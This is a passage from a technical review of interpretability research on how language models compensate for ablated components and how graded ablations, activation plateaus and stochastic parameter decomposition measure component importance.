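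Later work on particular tasks found a smaller role for normalisation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup name movers kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the normalisation factors were held at their values from the intact model. In models judging whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation.

Rushing and Nanda also traced compensation to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of the layer's 11,008, offset 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The top compensating neurons often lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. They varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly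 in both directions, so a few large responses can add up to more than the layer's total compensation.

### Dividing up the compensation

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided the compensation on IOI into separate sources. They removed retrieval heads, which find the relevant name earlier in the text, and left the copy suppression heads in place. The fall in the logit difference, H, is

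H = D − R − B − N.

Here D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads with the largest direct contributions produced 0.97 logits of compensation. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51 and normalisation for 0.14. When twenty or more heads were removed, the other components accounted for at least twice as much compensation as weaker copy suppression.

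Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data. They chose ablations that removed about 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model, then repeated the experiment with some of the responding heads fixed at their outputs from the intact model. The table shows results for the smallest model, a middle one and the largest.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall with all responses | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
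|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.078 | 0.728 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.316 | 1.770 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.878 | 1.018 |

In the smallest model, later layers compensated for slightly more than the ablation removed, while in the largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. One reason for the difference is that copy suppression removes 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so an ablation can undo less suppression in the larger model.

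The large model's backup heads still mattered. Holding the selected backup heads fixed increased the fall by 0.30, even though the net change in the other heads' direct contributions was only 0.07 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses spread over many heads may partly cancel in the sum, but have not tested this. Holding heads fixed also creates a mismatch, because it combines the removal with outputs computed when the removed heads were present, and that combination may never occur naturally. This mismatch could explain part of the harm in the two larger models, where the fall with both groups held fixed exceeds the contribution removed.

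Later layers can compensate for heads that are degraded but still running. Gupta and colleagues also stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at 4-bit precision, with deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Compensation as a by-product

Some compensation results from the way a network calculates, as with normalisation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes another case inside a single attention head. The head's attention weights must add up to 1. If it divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information, blocking one moves its share to the other, and the head's output stays the same unless both are blocked.

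Layers also oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). The pattern was absent at the start of training and grew during it. Patrawala and colleagues interpret it as each layer adding candidate features and the next layer removing the unsuitable ones.

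*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found a less selective cause. In many recent models, each MLP neuron has a gate that controls how much of its signal passes. A closed gate still lets through a small negative amount, because the usual gate functions dip slightly below zero. Added up over many neurons, this leak opposes whatever the MLP reads, with a strength of 15% to 46% of the input's size for the average direction. The MLP opposed the previous layer's output at another token more than that layer's output at the current token, so it was not selectively opposing unsuitable features.

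To test the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate function. The similarity between neighbouring layers went from −0.184 to +0.021, compared with −0.170 after the same training with the gate unchanged. When the similarity is negative, removing a layer's output also removes the next MLP's opposition to it, which would appear as compensation in an ablation study. But the averages do not predict the result for a particular component, because the MLPs amplify between a fifth and a third of directions.

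### Why networks compensate for damage they never meet

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small acquired its backup heads through dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. This would explain why the model can replace deleted attention heads, an ability that seems wasteful in normal use, when no heads are deleted.

Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla 7B shows the Hydra effect despite being trained without dropout. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, although it was weaker than in GPT-2. This difference is hard to interpret because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, while these Pythia models do not.

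Dropout may still strengthen compensation in models trained with it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for removing name mover head 9.9 grew steadily during further training on IOI sentences, and tentatively attributes this to dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit. The study did not test this explanation by training without dropout.

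If anything, the evidence on neighbouring layers suggests the opposite. Patrawala and colleagues found no systematic opposition in GPT-2 or Phi models and suggested that dropout might be the reason. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found weak opposition in Phi-3-mini after subtracting each layer's average output, so whether opposition appears in that model depends partly on how it is measured.

McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training occasionally breaks components, creating a "natural dropout". Rushing and Nanda proposed that many layers use the residual stream as a draft answer and correct its remaining errors. On this account, if one head fails to do a task, later heads capable of the same task can detect that it is still undone. In support, they found that backup name movers begin copying names when they receive the input that name movers normally read. However, induction heads and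 previous token heads did not seem to have replacements, which counts against the proposal.

Suppression is easier to explain because it is useful in an undamaged model. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changes GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. In the four smaller Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues studied, the preference for the correct name rises above its final level in the middle layers and then falls. In the two largest, the preference peaks at the output, and these models also have little suppression. Suppression also broadly followed the size of this overshoot during training. This fits the idea that suppression develops as a correction, but nobody intervened on the training to check.

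*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives more direct evidence that suppression serves the intact model. It studies a head that lowers the logit of the repeated name, the wrong answer on IOI. During training, this suppression became strong around the time the model recovered from below-chance performance. In the finished 160-million-parameter model, replacing the head's output with its mean cut the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131. A head like this is useful even when there is no damage to repair. Backup heads that copy the correct name have no comparably well-supported explanation.

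### What a deletion leaves open

Later layers can compensate for a removed component, so a small total effect does not show that the component contributed nothing. Gupta and colleagues estimated that removing heads that directly supply 0.5 logits in Pythia-410M raises the logit difference by about 0.05. Similarly, a direct effect does not show that the behaviour depends on the component, since the model does as well without these heads. A component can also matter without any direct effect. Early layers of Chinchilla 7B had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had large total effects.

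Rushing and Nanda argue that compensation is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. A few components are usually much more important than the rest, so they stand out even if later layers hide part of their effect. The argument fails when compensation is nearly complete, as in the smaller Pythia models, and it helps little with borderline components. Examining components one by one in the intact model does not solve the problem either, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that never matters.

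Even a correct measurement of compensation does not show what kind of response produced it. Suppose y = a + s, where a is 1 in the intact network and s is the output of a later component. The table gives two rules that s might follow.

| Value of a | Backup: s switches on when a is nearly gone | Standing opposition: s = 0.5 − 0.5a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

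Under both rules, s outputs nothing in the intact network and 0.5 after a is deleted. The direct effect is −1, the total effect is −0.5 and the compensation is 0.5. Under the backup rule, s responds only when a fails, whereas under the other rule a suppresses s even in the intact network, which is how Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair. A deletion can't distinguish the rules because it compares only a = 1 with a = 0, where both give the same output. Setting a to 0.5 does distinguish them, because s still outputs nothing under the backup rule but already produces half of its full response under the other.

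## Scaling a component by degrees

Weakening a component in steps gives a response curve, the output at each strength between full and zero. In the last example, one measurement at half strength was enough to distinguish a backup from standing opposition. Finding where a backup switches on, or whether damage increases gradually or suddenly, requires measurements at more strengths.

Researchers weaken components in two ways. Scaling, as before, multiplies a component's output a by a mask m. Interpolation moves the output towards a′, the component's value on a counterfactual input:

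a + k(a′ − a), with k going from 0 to 1.

Scaling is the special case of interpolation where a′ = 0 and k = 1 − m, but scaling can produce very different values from interpolation between the component's outputs on two inputs. If a component outputs 10 on one input and 8 on the other, interpolation stays between 8 and 10, whereas scaling soon reaches values the component may never produce.

### Two networks with the same deletion result

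In the counterweight network, y = a + r with r = −0.5a. We can compare it with a network that has a true backup, y = a + b′, where b′ is 0.5 if a is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Removing a lowers y by 0.5 in both networks, but their response curves differ.

| Strength of a | Counterweight: y | Fall | Backup: y | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
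| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.255 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the counterweight network, the output changes linearly with the component's strength. In the backup network, halving a does as much damage as deleting it, but weakening a to just below half strength activates b′ and restores almost all of the output. A researcher who tested only half strength and deletion would measure the same drop both times and miss the recovery between them.

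However, a straight line is not enough to identify a network, because scaling a alone also gives straight lines in the sole route, the joint requirement and the cancelling pair. Scaling a and b together distinguishes between the networks that contain both components.

| Network | y with a at strength m | y with a and b at strength m |
|---|---|---|
| Sole route | m | no b |
| Redundant pair | 1 | min(1, 2m) |
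| Joint requirement | m | m² |
| Cancelling pair | m | 1 |

In the redundant pair, scaling component a alone does not change the output at any strength, so the curve shows no more than deleting a did. Scaling both components does not change the output until each is below half strength. With both at 60%, the output is still 1, so scaling both mildly does not show the dependence that deleting both does.

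### Plateaus in language models

Language models also have ranges in which changing their internal activity barely affects the output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the residual stream vector at the last token of a text in an early layer of GPT-2 small, keeping the vector's length fixed. The predicted probabilities hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. They called the flat range around a real vector an activation plateau, but cautioned that the explanation could be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely away from natural inputs.

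Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated between the activity produced by two prompts. In one pair, both prompts began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended with "very" and the other with "in". When they interpolated between these after the first layer of Qwen2-0.5B, the output stayed close to its starting point, jumped, and then stayed close to its final value. Between similar prompts, such as those ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In randomly initialised models, the output changed at an almost constant rate, so models learn the plateaus before and after the jump during training.

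Plateaus build up over many layers. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the curve for GPT-2 Large became flatter at both ends and steeper in the middle as they put more layers between the intervention and the measurement. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP layers' outputs at their averages over the interpolation, but doing the same to the attention layers had little effect. The curves were almost identical in a version of the model without normalisation, although that version came from further training of the ordinary model.

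A half-strength intervention may not be a milder version of a full one, because a value midway between two natural activations can fall where the network is most sensitive. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) measured how fast later activity changes along a circle through two natural activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Between the two they typically found a barrier, a stretch where small steps have unusually large effects. Synthetic activations with similar statistics generally had no barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, where guessing would give 0.5.

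How far a push must go also depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, pushed early activity in six models along directions for concepts such as wealth and gender, and along mixtures of two such directions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the amounts of push along the two directions, each divided by the amount that would end the plateau alone. They fitted the edge of the plateau with

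u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ = 1.

If p = 2, splitting a push evenly between two equally sensitive directions does not change the total size required. The measured p was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. At p = 2.3, the even mixture must be about 5% larger than a push along either direction alone, so the concept directions differ only slightly from random ones. The six models included Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the exception among the model families they tried.

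These experiments all change the whole residual stream at one position, and a single component contributes only part of that stream, so they do not establish that individual components have thresholds. They do make it plausible that scaling a component to 80% could leave the output unchanged even though deleting it would matter. But *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports Lindsey's finding that dampening a sparse autoencoder's feature changed the model's predictions almost as much as ablating it. So one cannot infer the effect of deleting a component by scaling up the effect of a partial ablation in proportion.

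### Every replacement as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues used graded interpolation to study compensation in October 2026. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs per model. They measured the verdict margin, the average logit of the words for the correct verdict minus the average for the wrong one.

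In each model, the researchers identified a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they had on the partner statement reduced the margin by 52.7% to 56.6%.

Let a be a core neuron's output on a statement, a′ its output on the partner, and c = (a + a′)/2 the midpoint. Ahmad and colleagues express any replacement value v as a dose:

λ(v) = 2(c − v)/(a′ − a).

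The intact value has dose 1, the midpoint has dose 0 and the partner's value has dose −1. In terms of the interpolation above, the dose is λ = 1 − 2k. The usual ablations also have doses, but these depend on the data.

| Replacement | Dose | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2c/(a′ − a) | At 0 only if the midpoint is zero |
| Mean, ā | 2(c − ā)/(a′ − a) | At 0 on average for a balanced dataset, but often far from 0 for a single pair |
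| Resample from true and false statements | 2(c − v)/(a′ − a) for the value drawn | Near 1 or −1, depending on whether the donor has the same verdict |

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes well past the partner's value. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Mean ablation can also overshoot. If the neuron outputs 2.6 and 2.4 on another pair, and its mean over the dataset is 2, the dose on the true statement is −5. Ahmad and colleagues measured doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude under mean ablation. Under resampling from a balanced set, about half the draws leave the verdict signal nearly intact and the other half reverse it.

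Mean ablation also gave uneven doses on the IOI task, more so for some heads than others. The median dose was almost exactly 0 for name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of sentence pairs with head 9.6 and 8% with head 9.9.

### Counterweights and relays

To measure how a later component responds, Ahmad and colleagues nest one intervention inside another. They first set the core to dose λ and record the verdict margin, D(λ). They then repeat the run, but replace the output of a later component r with its output on the partner statement. In the partner run they also dose the core, placing it on the opposite side of the midpoint. The contribution of r is the margin lost by the replacement:

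E(λ) = D(λ) − D(λ, r replaced).

The value is positive when r supports the correct verdict and negative when r opposes it. In Gemma, for example, one neuron in layer 38 raises the logits of words like "wrong". On true statements, its contribution was −1.42 in the intact model and +0.47 when the core was at dose −1. At that dose, this neuron restored 17% of the margin lost on true statements and 25% on false ones.

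Ahmad and colleagues propose that the contribution follows an affine law, meaning a straight line that need not pass through zero:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The slope γ measures how strongly r's contribution depends on the core's dose, and the constant "own", which can differ between true and false statements, is the part that doesn't depend on it. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. On this account, compensation does not require any component to switch on after damage. Changing the dose from 1 to λ changes r's contribution by γ(λ − 1). If γ = −0.5, the contribution rises by 0.5 at dose 0 and by 1 at dose −1, so the same counterweight appears to compensate twice as much in the second case.

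They tested 81 later directions, most of them single neurons, and fitted a line for each one using doses 1, 0 and −1. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

They then measured responses at doses of ½ and −½, which they had left out of the fits. The lines explained 65% of the variation at these doses in Mistral, 80% in Gemma, and 90% to 91% in Qwen and Llama. The median error was 9% of a direction's range. Below −1 the responses levelled off, so the law applies only between −1 and 1.

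This nearly proportional response is consistent with the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim found weaker plateaus when fewer layers followed the intervention, and Ahmad and colleagues changed only one or two neurons, in the second half of each network. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves between similar prompts, and the paired statements that Ahmad and colleagues used were almost identical.

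The weights partly predict the size of the slopes. For each later component, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction the core writes to the residual stream with the directions the component reads. Closer alignment went with steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This suggests that the coupling is part of the trained network and not created by the intervention. But the alignment does not predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates about as well with the size of the component's contribution in the intact model as it does with the slopes.

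### Is compensation a standing coefficient?

The counterweights mostly oppose the verdict before any intervention, and the same responses appear in the four base models, before instruction tuning. This is good evidence that some of what looks like self-repair is opposition that was already there, as Ahmad and colleagues argue.

The evidence that the response is a straight line is weaker. A curve through the three fitted points predicted the responses at held-out doses better than the line did, with about one-sixth of the squared error (measured in units of the standard error). Joining neighbouring measurements reduced the error to a quarter of the line's. The curvature is small, and allowing for it changed the typical slope by only 0.6% to 2.5%. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim only that the line is a good approximation, not that it is better than every other smooth curve.

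The way they measure contributions can also make a threshold response look linear. Suppose two later components read only the core, and let t be the core's position, with t = 1 on the statement, t = −1 on its partner and t = 0 midway. The first component outputs −0.5t, which is linear. The second outputs max(0, −t), which is zero until the core passes the midpoint toward the partner. The partner run has the core at −λ, so the measured contribution is the component's output at t = λ minus its output at t = −λ.

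| Dose λ | Output of the proportional component | Output of the threshold component | Measured contribution of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| ½ | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The two components respond differently but give the same straight line. Any component in this simplified setting gives a straight line at the three fitted doses, because its contribution at 0 is zero and its contributions at 1 and −1 are equal and opposite. Only the measurements at ½ and −½ test the shape, and they would reveal a sudden jump at the midpoint but not a gradual rise that starts there.

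However, the threshold component is active on ordinary statements of the opposite kind, where the core is naturally below the midpoint, so it is not a backup that lies dormant until something breaks. A dormant backup would stay inactive across the whole range from −1 to 1 and have a slope of zero. A zero ablation with a dose of −2 might activate it, but the fitted lines would not show this.

The experiment on GPT-2 small avoids the mirrored comparison because its reported results take the replacement value from a partner run in which the core was not dosed. Ahmad and colleagues moved name movers 9.6 and 9.9 towards their outputs on a sentence with the two names swapped, and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. The seven counterweights among them had reliable slopes and nearly linear responses. Negative name mover 10.7, the copy suppression head, had the steepest slope, −0.886,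 seven times as large as the next. Among the backup name movers, 11.2 and 10.2 had slopes of −0.127 and −0.084. These two heads were also the ones whose effects changed most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers.

Negative name mover 11.10 gave a curved response, apparently because the name movers affect it largely through 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the name movers, the curve became almost straight. Backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6 did not respond measurably, but they could still be true backups. At dose −1 the name movers still copy a name, though a different one, so a head that takes over when no name has been copied would not be expected to respond. Interpolating between an attention head's outputs on two sentences may also never produce the state that deletion does, because those outputs are vectors and the line between them usually does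 not pass through zero.

The choice of components limits the conclusion further. Ahmad and colleagues selected directions in the four larger models because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore describes this selection, which would leave out any backup component whose weights do not affect such words. The four models also performed only one task, with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model but activates under ablation.

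Ahmad and colleagues estimated that rescaling by normalisation could have changed the contributions of three selected neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, by at most 4.5%. Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30% measures something different, a share of a head's lost direct effect. Rescaling alone cannot explain why the three neurons went from opposing the verdict to supporting it as the dose changed, because multiplying a contribution by a positive factor cannot reverse its sign.

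The interventions also affect the residual stream differently. If h is the stream and an intervention adds an amount δ along a direction w, the squared length becomes

‖h + δw‖² = ‖h‖² + 2δ(h·w) + δ²‖w‖².

Deleting a component usually shortens the stream, which amplifies the remaining contributions. A dosed swap instead inserts a signal for the opposite verdict. This makes the middle term negative, but the last term grows with the square of the dose and eventually lengthens the stream. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream did lengthen at larger doses, which weakened the remaining contributions. Ahmad and colleagues therefore do not extend their estimate to deletions, and they agree that researchers still need to control for normalisation when deleting components.

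## Random partial masks as a definition of importance

Scaling one component at a time shows how the output responds while the rest of the network is intact. Finding out how much of the network a behaviour can do without requires masking many components at once. One way is to learn the masks, using gradient descent to lower them as far as possible without spoiling the behaviour. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) mentions three examples from 2021, by Csordás et al., Cao et al. and Zhang et al.

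A learned mask identifies one set of components that can be removed together. In the cancelling pair, y = 1 + a − b, the search can set both masks to 0, even though removing either component alone changes the output. For this reason, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) doubt in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the parts kept by such a search reflect how the model works. The search tests the output only at the mask values it settles on, and usually for a whole set of inputs at once.

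Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced in June 2025, instead draws masks at random and requires the network's output to be preserved whichever masks are drawn. It uses this requirement to define how important each part of the network is on each input.

### Why SPD replaced gradient attributions

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, so that any one input needs only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring parts and trains them to reproduce the original output.

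A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a part. If the scores are wrong, APD trains the wrong parts to do the computation. The researcher also has to decide in advance how many parts to keep, and the results are very sensitive to this number. APD also needs a lot of memory, because each part is as large as the whole network. Braun and colleagues suspected that gradients made the method fragile, and suggested learning a mask for each part on each input instead.

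Before SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues used random ablation only to check their results. In a toy model with 100 inputs, they removed a random half of the parts. This barely changed the output if they spared the parts responsible for the active inputs, but changed it much more if they removed those too. Some parts also contributed slightly to the output for a second input, so removing them occasionally caused large errors. SPD makes a check of this kind the training objective. They credit Stefan Heimersheim with the idea of training on an early version of this random-mask loss.

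### How the method works

SPD starts by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ.

Piece c reads the activity along one direction, V_c, and writes a proportional amount along another, U_c. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns. Both directions are learned, so the researcher does not have to assume that the important parts are neurons or attention heads.

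Each piece also gets a causal importance value g_c(x), a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the input x. A small network predicts this value from the amount of activity that the piece reads. SPD then draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for each piece and calculates its mask:

m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) r_c.

The mask is therefore uniformly distributed between g_c(x) and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays intact, one with importance 0.95 can lose up to 5% of its strength, and one with importance 0 can lose any amount.

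SPD then runs the network with the masked weights Σ m_c U_c V_cᵀ and compares the output with the original. By definition, the two outputs should be nearly equal for every possible choice of the random numbers. There are infinitely many choices, so training samples them, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that one draw per training step was enough. SPD's 2026 successor also trains on worst-case masks, because random draws missed failures in language models.

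The full loss has four terms:

L = L_weights + β₁ L_random + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ g_c(x)ᵖ.

L_weights is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. The paper calls this term faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. L_random measures how far the output moves under random masks. L_layer does the same while masking one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalises importance. Without it, giving every piece an importance of 1 would be a perfect solution, because no mask could then remove anything.

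The random-mask loss raises a piece's importance g when weakening that piece changes the output, and the penalty lowers g otherwise. Even a piece with importance 0 is usually partly switched on, so training can still correct it if its value is wrong. In APD, training corrected only the selected pieces in this way.

The importance values are predictions, and in the original method each prediction uses only local information. In the redundant pair, y = min(1, a + b), a must stay fully intact on inputs where a is 1 and b is 0. A predictor that reads only a cannot distinguish these from inputs where b could compensate for ablating a, so it has to predict an importance of 1 for both. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged that predictors might need information from elsewhere in the network, and the successor method gives them activity from every layer.

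### Why the masks are random and partial

A rank-one piece can be idle on an input because the activations have no component along the direction it reads, or because nothing later in the network responds to what it writes. In both cases, removing half of the piece should be as harmless as removing all of it, however much of the other idle pieces is also removed.

*Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an explainer on which the SPD authors gave feedback, describes how SPD could go wrong if it fixed every mask at g. Suppose a matrix copies a two-dimensional input unchanged. The correct split has one piece for each axis, and a diagonal input needs both. An incorrect split has pieces pointing in many directions around a circle, and the importance predictors switch on only the one that matches the input. Extra pieces that are never needed make the sum equal the original matrix. This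 split would incur a lower penalty because it uses fewer pieces per input, but the predictors would be doing part of the computation.

A small version shows how random masks expose this. Let the pieces point at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, and let the inputs have length 1 and lie along the same directions. The four pieces add up to twice the original matrix, so two filler pieces, one for each axis, have to subtract it once. On the input (1, 0), the 0° piece gives the right output by itself. If p and q are the masks of the 45° and 135° pieces, and f is the mask of the filler for the first axis, the output is

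(1 + ½p + ½q − f, ½p − ½q).

This equals (1, 0) when all three masks are 0 or all three are 1, but it is (0, 0) when only the filler is on and (2, 0) when only the filler is off. With independent random masks, the average squared error is 1/6 on each of the four inputs, so training penalises the cheat.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives another reason to require that the parts an input doesn't need be removable in any combination. If those parts are harmless whether present or absent, the parts needed for one input can be combined with those needed for another, and the combined set will still work for both. Explanations of single inputs then add up to an explanation of the model. Without this requirement, a decomposition could use a separate part for each training example and reproduce every output without revealing anything about the original computation.

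### What the definition implies for the test networks

We apply the definition to the five test networks by treating each component as one piece. The table gives the importance values that keep the output exactly constant under every permitted mask when a = b = 1.

| Network | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Sole route | g_a = 1 |
| Redundant pair | g_a + g_b ≥ 1 |
| Joint requirement | g_a = g_b = 1 |
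| Cancelling pair | g_a = g_b = 1 |
| Counterweight | g_a = g_r = 1 |

In the cancelling pair, the output stays at 1 only if the two masks are equal. Independent random masks differ, so both components must have importance 1. This corrects the result from the learned mask, which could discard both.

The redundant pair has many solutions, because y = min(1, m_a + m_b) stays at 1 whenever the masks sum to at least 1. Which of these solutions minimize the penalty depends on the exponent p.

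| Exponent p | Cost of (0.5, 0.5) | Cost of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.52 | 1 |

The importance assigned to each component depends on the penalty's exponent, even when the network is the same. With an exponent of 2, the even split has the lowest penalty, so both components count as half important. With an exponent of 0.4, the penalty is lowest when one component has an importance of 1 and the other 0. Since a and b are interchangeable, chance differences in training determine which one gets the 1.

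Published work has used exponents above, at and below 1. Bushnaq and colleagues used 1 for their two smallest toy models and 2 for the others. The successor method lowers the exponent steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training, because high exponents are easier to optimise and low ones come closer to counting the active pieces. The exponent falls below 1 after 62.5% of the run, and from then on a one-sided split of a redundant pair has a lower penalty than an even one.

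Bushnaq and colleagues argue that an exponent above 1 does not encourage needless splitting, because if training splits a necessary piece in two, both halves are still necessary and the penalty rises. This holds when the output needs both halves, but in the redundant pair the output needs only one. They also expected many exponents to work about equally well on some of their toy models, which is plausible for models without much redundancy.

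The penalty can also hide redundancy inside a single piece. Suppose a and b read the same signal through the same weight matrix. One rank-one piece can then write to both, and a mask m on it gives y = min(1, 2m). This piece needs an importance of only 0.5, so its penalty is 0.25 with an exponent of 2 and 0.76 with an exponent of 0.4. Both values are lower than the penalty for any solution with separate pieces, so the researcher would see a single piece with an importance of 0.5 instead of two interchangeable routes. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* lists models with many redundant modules as an open problem for this kind of ablation.

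The values (1, 0) guarantee only that a is enough to keep y at 1, however much of b is removed. An importance of 1 therefore doesn't mean that removing the component would change the output. If a is removed and b is intact, y is still 1.

Compensation can have a similar effect. Suppose y = a + s, where a is normally 1 and a backup s supplies the missing 1 − a if a falls below 0.5 and is otherwise 0. Deleting a leaves y at 1, but weakening it to 75% lowers y to 0.75. SPD must assign an importance of 1 to a, because the output has to stay the same at every strength the masks allow. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a piece can be causally important in their sense even though self-repair makes the output independent of it.

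### Masks on weights and unnatural activity

Masking weights removes the need to choose a replacement activation, such as a mean or a value from another input, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* presents as an advantage over activation patching. Fully masking a piece is still a zero ablation, though of a learned direction instead of a whole neuron or head. The masked matrix outputs Σ m_c U_c (V_c · h), where h is its input and m_c is the mask on piece c, so setting m_c to zero sets that piece's contribution to zero.

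Learning the directions can avoid some of the problems with unnatural states. In the earlier network y = b + 3|a − b|, a and b are equal on every natural input. If we mask a and b themselves, any mismatch between the masks changes the output, so both need an importance of 1 whenever they are active, although a contributes nothing on natural inputs.

Now suppose a weight matrix first computes b and a − b, from which the network calculates y. SPD can split the matrix into one piece that reads b and another that reads a − b. The second piece always reads 0 on natural inputs, so masking it changes nothing and its importance is 0. This correctly shows that the output comes from b. SPD could also split the matrix into one piece that reads a and another that reads b, but both would then need an importance of 1. The penalty favours the first split because it is half as large there.

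Such a split doesn't always exist. Each draw weakens every idle piece by a different amount, so later layers can receive combinations of activity that no natural input produces. The definition requires the output to stay the same for these combinations too. A piece may therefore get a high importance because weakening it disturbs later layers, even if it supplies nothing they need in normal operation.

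### Results on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD only on toy models. The simplest compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each input is active only 5% of the time, so the model usually needs just the columns of W that belong to the few active inputs. Each piece should therefore be a single column. The table compares the results with APD's on two measures, both of which should be 1. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between each column and its best-matching piece, and relative length is the piece's length divided by the column's.

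| Inputs and dimensions | APD similarity | APD relative length | SPD similarity | SPD relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

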